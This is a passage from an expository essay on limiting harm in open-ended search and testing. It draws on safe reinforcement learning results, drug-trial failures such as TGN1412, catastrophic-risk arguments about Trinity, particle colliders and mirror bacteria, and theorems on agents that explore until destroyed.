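On the most rugged problems with a few dominant bits, an evolutionary algorithm with a conventional set-up came to an end after only about 25 generations on average, because it had no population left. Stronger selection in favour of high scorers helped to keep the population alive for longer. Higher mutation rates and more crossover used it up faster. The best scores on one rugged problem type, averaged over the runs, show how much this changes the ranking of the methods:

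| Search setting (one bit changed per mutation unless stated) | When failures cost nothing | When failures are lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hill-climbers, each improving its own candidate | 0.7434 | 0.6651 |
| Strong selection, no crossover | 0.7275 | 0.7072 |
| Strong selection, no crossover, two bits changed | 0.7294 | 0.6770 |
| Strong selection, crossover half the time | 0.7265 | 0.6936 |
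| Breeding only from the current best | 0.7207 | 0.7102 |
| Random sampling | 0.6524 | 0.6320 |

The independent hill-climbers did best when failures had no consequences, but did worse than every setting in the table except random sampling when failures were lethal. Breeding only from the current best candidate went from second worst to best when failures became lethal. Allmendinger and Knowles explain that variety and randomness produce candidates unlike the surviving ones, and these candidates are more likely to be lethal.

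This is a problem for open-ended search. The results may also overstate the benefits of strong selection. In these experiments a candidate was lethal because it scored badly, so selecting for high scores also selected for safety. Where dangerous candidates score well, as in the trace, strong selection could steer the search towards them.

Allmendinger and Knowles also tried different population sizes with the total fixed at 6,000 tests. When failures were lethal, many prototypes over few generations worked better than the reverse. They advise spending money on more prototypes at the start rather than on a longer search.

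They do not think a search should try to avoid every loss. They argue that if any untested design might be lethal, permitting only safe tests would rule out every new design. This follows from the assumption, but the assumption is strong, because a new design often resembles old ones closely enough for an informed guess. They themselves suggest checking new designs against earlier results and not uploading those that look lethal, an idea that violation-avoidance methods also use.

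### Violations during training

More recent figures come from research on safe reinforcement learning, nearly all of them from simulations. Zhang and colleagues measured how often learners violated their constraint during training. With the standard Lagrange multiplier, the widely used algorithm PPO had a violation rate of about 68% in the CarPush task and 81% in the RacecarGoal task. Their method of adjusting the multiplier reduced these rates to 42% and 47%. The best combination they tested, which used the algorithm TRPO, still had rates of 29% and 34%.

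So a better penalty can prevent many violations, but the new method does not try to prevent the early ones. It starts with a loose limit, equal to the untrained policy's cost, and tightens it gradually, because enforcing the real limit from the start makes learning unstable.

Final results can hide what happened on the way. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained several safe-learning methods for 500 million steps in a set of simulated robot tasks. For four of the methods they also computed the average overshoot during training:

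CumViol = 1/(d · (T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

C(t) is the cost of an episode after t steps of training, d is the limit, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to its end, T₁. A value of 1 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 100% on average.

In one task, a humanoid robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. At the end of training, all four methods kept the cost within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier, one of them with a cost above 1. In two tasks with a simpler robot, all four had noticeable violations, since the agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them". In two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, but even a learner that ignored safety ended up within it.

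These figures also leave out some harm, because the constraint applies to an average. The limit in *CRAX* was 25 points per episode, so if each unsafe step adds one point, a robot can take 25 unsafe steps in every episode and still count as safe. That may be acceptable for brief speeding, but not for collisions with people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning, and that physical systems often still need separate safeguards.

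A larger multiplier may not remove the remaining violations. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on simulated building controllers that had to save energy while keeping the temperature comfortable. In all ten runs the multiplier climbed to its ceiling of 100, fifty times the largest fixed weight. The two Lagrangian controllers still left 7.49 and 12.65 kelvin-hours of discomfort, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfortable range for one hour. Some episodes began with the building already too hot or too cold, so no policy could have avoided every violation. The high multiplier reduced discomfort compared with the largest fixed weight, but increased energy use.

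*Learning When to Act* (2026) separates the effect of a penalty from the effect of missing information by comparing two versions of a system that use the same safety check. In both, a policy decides how long to wait before it next corrects the motion of a simulated machine, and the check predicts whether the wait would be dangerous. In the first version, the check overrides the policy, so there are no hard violations by construction. In the second, the check only triggers a Lagrangian penalty and the wait goes ahead. The best saved policies of the second version had hard-violation rates of 7.95% with a pendulum and 35.40% with a quadrotor drone, and the policies at the end of training did worse. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best policies had almost no hard violations but had to make corrections about twice as often.

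In this case the warning came in time, but the penalty version did not use it to stop the action. A prediction of danger therefore has to be able to stop the test.

Methods that block or correct actions can greatly reduce failures. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a learner that uses a model of the system to filter its actions. In two simulated tasks, it accumulated at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other methods compared. But such counts depend on when the counting starts. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a policy that steps in to prevent falls, and its count includes falls during that policy's own training. The totals were 17,723 for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and 5,469 for the robot dog Go1. The method moves most falls into an earlier phase, in simulation or in a controlled rig, where they do little harm. That may be all a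 laboratory needs, but anyone approving such a search should ask about failures in both phases.

### Constraints that need no test

The proof assumes that only a test can reveal the violation. This is false for what Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, call a priori constraints. They write about problems in which each test is a run of a computer simulation. The algorithm can check an a priori constraint, such as an upper limit on an input, without running the simulation, but it needs a run to check a simulation-based constraint.

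If the constraint is a priori, the algorithm can compute v between lines 1 and 2 and return to line 1 when the candidate fails. The death penalty then becomes a screen, because the same rule now prevents the test. Le Digabel and Wild similarly recommend that a solver check certain a priori constraints first and skip the simulation if a candidate fails, which saves computing time. With a physical test, this order can also save the equipment.

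The motor limits on Mouret and Clune's soft arm were a priori constraints, because the algorithm could check the three numbers before the arm moved. The 100-milligram limit at Texas Tech was also an a priori constraint, because the students could have worked out the size of a batch before making it. A limit on batch size can reduce the damage even when nobody can predict whether the compound will explode.

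Whether a constraint is a priori depends partly on how people write the problem. Le Digabel and Wild point out that a simple bound may appear as a formula or only as an output of the black box. In the trace, an engineer who knew about the danger above 5 could add the condition x ≤ 5, and the search would never test 5.5. An engineer can also judge an untested candidate from indirect knowledge, such as a bound on how quickly the safety function can change, which is the basis of Lipschitz screening.

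In the same taxonomy, an "unrelaxable" constraint is one that a candidate must satisfy for the simulation to give meaningful results. This term is also easy to misread, because it sounds like a constraint that must never be broken for safety's sake. One of Le Digabel and Wild's examples is a groundwater model that can simulate taking water out of wells but not putting it in, so a negative pumping rate produces nonsense but hurts nobody. They class a warning that toxicity has reached a certain level as "relaxable", because the simulator still works properly above that level, even though this would be the constraint to worry about most in a test on living people.

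Hidden constraints are ones that nobody has stated, and they typically show up when a simulation crashes. They can be common. Andrés-Thió, Audet and colleagues (2024), in *solar*, mention a study of helicopter rotor blade vibration in which about 60% of the simulation runs failed to return a value. A priori checks can't include a constraint that nobody has thought of, and a physical test may reveal one through an accident.

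*solar*, a set of ten design problems for a simulated solar power plant, gives some idea of how far a priori checks can reach in engineering. Of its 96 constraints, 38 are a priori and 58 need a simulation. The proportions vary a good deal between problems. One problem, which minimizes the cost of heat storage, has six constraints that all need a simulation.

Andrés-Thió and colleagues also include a version of this storage problem that converts its six constraints into penalties. The score is now the scaled cost plus half the weighted sum of the squared violations. Their summary of the problems lists this version as having no constraints, although the simulator still has to run before anyone knows whether a design violates one of the original six. If the test were physical, a reviewer who looked only at the list of constraints would conclude that nothing could go wrong. Reading the formula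 for the score would help, because each penalty term describes a limit that the designers expect some tests to violate.

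## Deciding how much harm the tests may do

A penalty doesn't set how many violations are acceptable. Somebody should set that number, called the safety budget, before the search starts, because once a search is producing good candidates, people will find reasons to accept one more accident. The budget is easiest to set when the tests can destroy only things that money can replace.

### Losses that can be counted

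In *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) base the limit on unsafe tests on the number of robots when a laboratory has spares. They add that medical applications usually allow no unsafe tests.

Suppose a laboratory has three identical robots and needs one intact at the end, so its budget is two wrecked robots. It plans to test 200 controllers, and 1% of the controllers its search proposes would wreck a robot. The tests would wreck two robots on average, which matches the budget, but the number varies by chance, and the laboratory has a 32% chance of losing all three before it finishes. With six robots, the chance of losing them all would be 1.6%. The planner should therefore consider unlucky runs as well as the average one.

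One crash can also cause several kinds of loss. If the robot can hit a technician, the laboratory needs a separate limit on injuries, and buying more robots does not raise that limit.

### Losses that must not happen

A budget of zero does not make harm impossible. The planner still has to say how large a chance of harm is acceptable, and then work out whether the search stays below it. If every test has the same probability p of doing harm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n tests is

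1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a harm rate of 1% and 200 tests, this comes to 87%.

Now suppose the laboratory adds a screen that catches 95% of harmful candidates and rarely rejects a harmless one. It still runs 200 tests, but only on candidates that passed. About one in 2,000 of these is harmful, so the chance that at least one test does harm falls to about 10%. False alarms raise this chance because they remove harmless candidates from the pool. If the screen also rejected half of the harmless candidates, the chance would be 18%.

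Keeping the chance below 1% requires a harm rate of no more than about 1 in 20,000 per test, so the screen would have to catch 99.5% of harmful candidates. The laboratory could instead keep the weaker screen and stop after 19 tests, but few open-ended searches could find much in 19 tests.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for a search that breeds new candidates from old ones. A harmful feature can spread through a whole family of candidates, so harms tend to cluster. For the same average rate, more runs will have no accidents than the formula predicts, but the bad runs will be worse.

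### Why harmless tests prove so little

The laboratory might check whether it had reached 1 in 20,000 by counting harmless tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without it, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3. If the true rate were above this limit, n operations in a row without the complication would happen less than 5% of the time.

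After 200 harmless tests, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 1.5%, so the laboratory could not even rule out the 1% rate it began with. Confirming a rate of 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 harmless tests, 300 times as many as the search itself. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 20,000, the laboratory would have a 95% chance of doing harm at least once during those tests.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found the same obstacle in life-critical software. Classical statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing, and models of how reliability grows over time do not remove that need. In an open-ended search, the candidates also keep changing, so 60,000 harmless tests of last month's candidates may provide little evidence about today's.

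The assurance therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a motor too weak to break the arm whatever the controller does. The laboratory can also test the screen instead of the candidates. If the screen catches all of 600 examples already known to be harmful, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 0.5%, and nobody has to run the examples. But this result applies only to the kinds of harm the examples represent.

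### Batch size

The number of tests a laboratory starts before it reads any results also affects the harm. Suppose a search proposes 20 candidates and each has a 10% chance of doing harm. If the laboratory tests them all at once, it should expect two of them to do harm. If it tests them one at a time and stops at the first harm, at most one will.

| Candidates tested at once | Rounds needed for all 20 | Expected harms | Most harms possible |
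|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 5 | up to 4 | 1.07 | 5 |
| 1 | up to 20 | 0.88 | 1 |

These averages assume the candidates' harms are independent. Small batches help much more when the harms share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new drug is dangerous to everyone at the chosen dose. Giving it to six people at once causes 0.6 harms on average. Giving it to one person first, and stopping if that person falls ill, causes 0.1. If each person instead had a separate 10% risk, going one at a time would reduce the average only from 0.6 to 0.47.

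All this depends on harm showing up before the next test starts. A laboratory that tests a candidate every ten minutes gains nothing from it if the damage takes an hour to appear.

### The TGN1412 trial

This happened in London on 13 March 2006, in the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412. The German company TeGenero had developed it to stimulate T cells, a type of white blood cell, and hoped to use it against autoimmune diseases and a form of cancer. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial. Of the eight healthy young men who took part, six received 0.1 milligrams of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, and two received salt water as a placebo. The first infusion began at 8 a.m. and the others followed at ten-minute intervals, each lasting three to six minutes.

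Five of the six men who received the drug developed severe headaches, typically an hour after their infusion. All six soon had a violent inflammatory reaction, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

The dose had seemed very cautious because it was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). TeGenero had also foreseen the type of reaction that occurred. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics committee, on the company's notepaper, that called the risk low but said nobody could completely exclude it.

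According to the Royal Statistical Society, the trial's organisers intended to treat four groups of eight, with doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram, and to observe each group for at least 14 days before treating the next. Within a group, however, they left only ten minutes between one man and the next. The 14-day wait could protect later groups if the first dose proved harmful, but it came too late to protect the other men in the first group.

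Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already unwell when the last one received the drug. But stopping at the first symptom would have spared at most two men, because the headaches began at least 50 minutes after an infusion and all eight infusions started within about 70 minutes. Waiting several hours between infusions would probably have spared five of the six who received the drug.

The Royal Statistical Society found no compelling reason to treat volunteers at the same time, apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements. It called for a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge. If the organisers treat twelve people in pairs, one with the drug and one with a placebo, they need five intervals. Treating them one at a time in random order takes eleven, but makes it harder for anyone to guess who received the drug.

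The interval between tests must also allow for the time it takes to get results, because a result that arrives after the next test has begun cannot prevent it. In the TGN1412 trial, an outside laboratory analysed the blood samples, and Suntharalingam and colleagues note that the results were not available while the men's condition was getting worse.

### Dosing one person first

Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that an expert group, set up by the British government after the trial, proposed giving the first dose in similar trials to only one person. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now recommends this for the first dose in every group. One person receives the drug, possibly alongside one who receives a placebo, and the investigators wait and review the data before treating the rest.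 They may depart from this if they can justify it scientifically. The length of the wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and on how uncertain its effects are.

The volunteer who goes first makes a sacrifice, but that person's good health proves little if susceptibility varies. If a drug harms one person in ten, the first volunteer will be fine nine times out of ten. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* therefore suggests that some trials may need several such pairs, at least 24 hours apart.

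One volunteer died in a French drug trial in January 2016. The organisers had dosed two volunteers ahead of the others only once, at the lowest dose. But dosing one person a day early would probably not have prevented the death, because the man fell ill on his fifth day of taking the drug. The interval has to be at least as long as the harm takes to appear, and for a new drug that delay may be unknown.

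Harm can take a very long time to appear. An early study of the hepatitis drug fialuridine treated 43 patients for two to four weeks and initially revealed no liver damage. In the next trial, which Attarwala also reviews, one patient suddenly developed it in the 13th week. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients still fell severely ill, and five of them died. When harm is delayed like this, stopping at the first sign of it is too late, and only a limit on the number of people treated can keep the loss small.

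### Increasing the dose in steps

A laboratory can also reduce the harm of each test by starting small. In drug trials this is called dose escalation. The investigators begin with a dose they expect to be safe, check the results, and increase it step by step.

Investigators commonly work out the first human dose of a drug from one of two starting points. One is the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect in animals, which they convert to a human dose and then reduce by a safety factor. The other is the lowest dose they expect to have any biological effect in humans. The two doses can differ greatly when a drug acts more strongly in people than in animals, as TGN1412 did. The European Medicines Agency wants the choice to depend on how uncertain the evidence is.

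The agency also wants the trial plan to state a maximum exposure and the largest permitted dose increase between groups. Increases should be smaller where the effect rises steeply with the dose. In the French trial, according to Bird and colleagues, the organisers gave one group 20 milligrams a day and the next 50, a dose the approved plan did not mention. The drug was meant to block an enzyme, and later analyses showed that 5 milligrams already blocked it completely, so higher doses could do more harm with hardly any further effect on the enzyme.

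The Royal Statistical Society describes a more mathematical way to choose the next dose x. A model estimates p₁(x), the probability that the dose works without toxic effects, and p₂(x), the probability that it is toxic. The investigators choose the dose with the highest value of

p₁(x) − λ · p₂(x), but only among doses for which p₂(x) < π₀

λ is a number between 0 and 1, and π₀ is the highest probability of toxicity that they decided in advance to accept. The first part is a penalty, and the condition after it is a screen. Both use a prediction, so they can act before anyone receives the dose. They are only as good as the model, though, which has little data at the start.

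The same approach works for other tests. A laboratory can run a new robot controller at a tenth of full speed, or give an unknown program access to one empty folder before giving it access to a server. The Texas Tech students skipped the intermediate steps. But escalation helps only if a small test gives some warning of what a larger one will do. Some harms appear only above a threshold, so a controller that is stable at low speed may suddenly become unstable at a higher one.

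### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states in advance which results will end the tests. The French trial had one, but it was very weak. As Bird and colleagues explain, six people in each group received the drug. The guideline in the trial plan advised against a higher dose if four or more of them had the same kind of severe reaction, so half of those treated could have had severe reactions without triggering it. For abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart traces, the threshold was all six.

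It also dealt with raising the dose for the next group, but the immediate danger was to the current group. The first man went to hospital on the evening of 10 January. At about eight the next morning, the organisers gave the other members of his group their sixth dose. Four of the five who received the drug that morning developed symptoms or went to hospital over the next two days, and the fifth went to hospital as a precaution.

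The European Medicines Agency's guideline is much stricter. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two members of the same group. "Serious" refers to the consequences, such as a stay in hospital, and "severe" to the intensity. The rule must also specify whether the stop is final or temporary. If a dose triggers a rule against going higher, the investigators may not repeat that dose.

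*Stopping rules for dose escalation* accepts that decisions about the next dose involve subjective judgement, and warns against rigid rules that only look quantitative. The warning is reasonable, since no list can cover every symptom. But judgement failed in the French trial, where, according to Bird and colleagues, the safety committee decided that visual disturbances in two volunteers at 10 milligrams had nothing to do with the drug and allowed the dose to be doubled. A sensible compromise is to let people stop earlier than the rule requires, but never later. The people who decide should also include some with no stake in the result, which was not required of the French committee.

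### When the harm has no limit

Spare robots, small batches and stopping rules only help if somebody is left after the first accident to do better next time. If a single test could kill millions of people, or everyone, the harm budget must be zero, and the planner has to rely on an argument that the catastrophe will not happen.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what such an argument is worth if it might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

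P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is correct. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, making it about a thousand times the reported figure.

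The guess of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can be compared with retraction rates. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Retractions miss many errors, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

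They distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, illustrates a mistake in the model. Its designers predicted an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it reached 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

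A long argument has many steps that could be wrong. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, one analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if it hadn't, nobody would have been alive to observe that. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year.

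Some risk estimates are so small that only the possibility of a flaw in the argument behind them matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of such experiments, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of an error in any human argument is far higher than that.

### Objections to the formula

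One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues agree that this is generally true, but when the reported risk is one in a billion, the actual risk can be much higher and only very slightly lower.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the risks cancel out. The judgment then depends heavily on whether a plausible mechanism exists, and people may disagree about what counts as one.

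The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof of safety does not make the test dangerous, just as a wrong proof that a bridge will stand does not make it fall. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use. In the example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would reduce the total risk from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The formula alone therefore cannot settle whether to run a test, but it shows that making the reported estimate even smaller is wasted effort if nobody has checked the reasoning.

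A second, independent argument helps much more. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million cases. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva, combined arguments in this way. It argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that they would be harmless for another reason if they did not, and that the survival of certain dense stars ruled out the remaining danger. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the arguments do not share a mistake. Butler and Finelli question the similar assumption that separately written versions of a program, used as backups, fail independently.

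### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that such a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

Hans Bethe and others calculated that this would not happen, because the air would lose energy too quickly. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, after the test. They concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

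If the energy argument was sound, the risk was practically zero, so nearly all the risk came from the chance that the argument was flawed. With the same two illustrative values of 1 in 1,000, the risk would have been one in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss would have been about 2,300 lives, not counting future generations. We now know that the air does not ignite, but the people who approved the test had only the calculation. Castle Bravo later showed that scientists from the same laboratory could overlook an important fusion reaction.

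The case for going ahead was good. Several capable physicists had checked the argument, and refusing the test would not have removed the danger unless the government also gave up the bomb. Three weeks later, the United States dropped a bomb of a different, untested design on Hiroshima. If air could ignite, that explosion might have ignited it too.

The case for waiting was that if the test had ignited the air, nobody would have survived to learn from it. More calculation and laboratory measurements of how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse could have reduced the uncertainty at far less risk. Germany had also surrendered in May, so the fear of a German bomb was no longer a reason to hurry, although the war with Japan continued.

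### Mirror bacteria

Biologists now face a similar decision. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and living things use almost only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror proteins.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might not detect reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect mirror bacteria. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would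 be safe.

Mirror bacteria might find food in nature, which weakens the argument that they are safe because they would starve. Most natural food has the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can live on those. The argument that a secure laboratory would contain them holds only if no person makes a mistake and no seal fails for as long as the bacteria exist.

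Suppose, for illustration, that a combined safety argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10. The risk would be 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 10 figure is much higher than the one in the Trinity example because specialists have described in some detail how the harm could occur. Bacteria also multiply, so a single successful test could be enough to cause catastrophe, and limiting the number of tests would not limit the damage.

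The case for continuing is stronger for the work that leads up to a mirror cell than for the cell itself. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can produce many of them without any mirror organism, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," which warned against creating mirror cells, does not call for stopping this work. Some people worry that broad restrictions would hold back useful chemistry because of a distant and uncertain danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which intermediate steps to allow, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins.

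### Running or refusing the test

Refusing a test has drawbacks too. If nobody tries a drug on a few closely watched volunteers, either patients never get it or the first patients take the same risk with less supervision. A cautious laboratory that holds back may also leave the research to a careless one. When the worst outcome is a broken robot, these drawbacks can easily outweigh the harm from testing, and allowing some harm is reasonable. When volunteers might be injured, their informed consent matters as well, and a high expected benefit does not replace it.

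When the possible harm has no limit, the benefit has to outweigh the loss multiplied by the full P(X), which accounts for the chance that the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues considered the Large Hadron Collider, with 6.5 billion people at risk. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The collider went ahead without disaster, which is reassuring about the collider but doesn't show that the approval process was good enough for the next experiment.

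People who want a particular result also tend to find arguments for it. This applies to opponents of a test as much as to its supporters, so the decision should not rest with either group alone. Whoever refuses a test should state what evidence would change the decision and how someone could obtain it safely. For a drug, the evidence might come from a study on human cells in a dish. For a mirror bacterium, it could come from experiments on how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but not from making the bacterium.

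## What a search cannot learn without risk or help

An experiment on how immune cells respond to mirror proteins is itself a test, and biologists have to judge it safe before they run it. They can do so because they know from work on ordinary proteins that a protein, unlike a bacterium, cannot multiply. A search that starts without such knowledge has no basis for judging the safety of any test in advance.

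Liaw and Plaut (2025) call this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*. An agent has two actions. One brings an unlimited reward and the other an unlimited loss, but the agent cannot tell which is which beforehand, so it can only guess.

Refusing to act avoids the loss but teaches the agent nothing. Liaw and Plaut study an agent with a policy that works on familiar inputs. For each new input, the agent either follows the policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstains and earns zero. Suppose it faces 1,000 inputs, each 1,000 units away from anything familiar. Its experience fits both a world where the policy always earns 1 and a world where the reward falls by 1 for every unit of distance. Never trying gives up a total of 1,000 in the first world, but a single attempt loses 999 in the second. When all inputs are this unfamiliar, no algorithm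 can guarantee that its average loss per round will shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does better when the inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, because it follows the policy only near familiar inputs. An open-ended search deliberately moves away from them. The algorithm also relies on a limit to how fast the reward can change with distance, which is a form of prior knowledge.

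### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an agent that never stops checking for something better. The agent cannot restart. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can follow any probabilistic rule that a computer could calculate, and the agent does not know which.

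Let V(h) be the reward that the agent can expect from now on, given its history h, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V\*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1

A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. Even the strong version is a modest standard, because both values are measured from the agent's current situation. For example, a robot that has wrecked its only arm only has to do as well as a robot without an arm can.

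Yet Cohen and colleagues prove that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, such an agent will try every computable way of acting from that situation, for any given number of steps, infinitely often.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent keeps passing a red button but only ever presses it nine times. A second environment behaves identically until the tenth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it never makes the tenth press in the second one either. It therefore forgoes the maximum reward every time it passes the button and never closes the gap with an optimal agent, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any other number of presses.

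This requires the agent to already be earning less than the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption, which states that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. They say their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

Their Theorem 1 follows directly. Under the No Heaven assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which some policy has at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. Since the agent keeps trying that policy, the chance that the event has still not happened after N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

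The title refers to the event "the agent is destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" open. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. "Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible, so the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, and compare it to a mental hospital where patients cannot have pens.

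They concede that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program, which was never able to destroy itself. It does not suit many searches either. A robot arm whose motor is too weak to break it counts as "incapacitated" but works perfectly well. The event in the theorem can also be an injury to a bystander, which a laboratory wants to be inaccessible.

### How much of this applies to novelty search

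The theorem does not cover the searches in use today. Novelty search and MAP-Elites are not guaranteed to behave near-optimally in every computable environment, and their runs end. The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, so a run of 640 tests might stop long before it. Many searches return their equipment to the same starting position before each test, whereas the agent in the theorem is never reset.

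*Novelty search*, a theoretical paper on the method of that name, argues that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. If 5% of possible behaviours were crashes, about 5% of the tests in a long run would be crashes.

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, proved an upper limit on the average number of tests a simple version of MAP-Elites needs to fill every cell of its map. Their candidates are strings of n bits, and each cell holds strings with a particular number of ones. The average grows no faster than n² log n. For 20 bits, their proof gives an upper limit of about 8,000 on the average number of tests. Random sampling would need about a million tests on average to find the one string that consists entirely of ones.

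This limit holds whatever the scores are. If testing the all-ones string wrecked the laboratory, a huge penalty on its score would not stop the search from testing it, because an empty cell accepts any candidate. Real maps are less orderly than this one, and a search may never find a way into some cells. But if a user includes a cell that only dangerous candidates can fill, the search cannot complete the map without testing one.

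The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable explanations of its observations. AIXI may at some point calculate that further exploration is not worth the risk and stop exploring, in which case it may miss something better. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

### Asking a mentor

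Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be very good at the task, but the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear.

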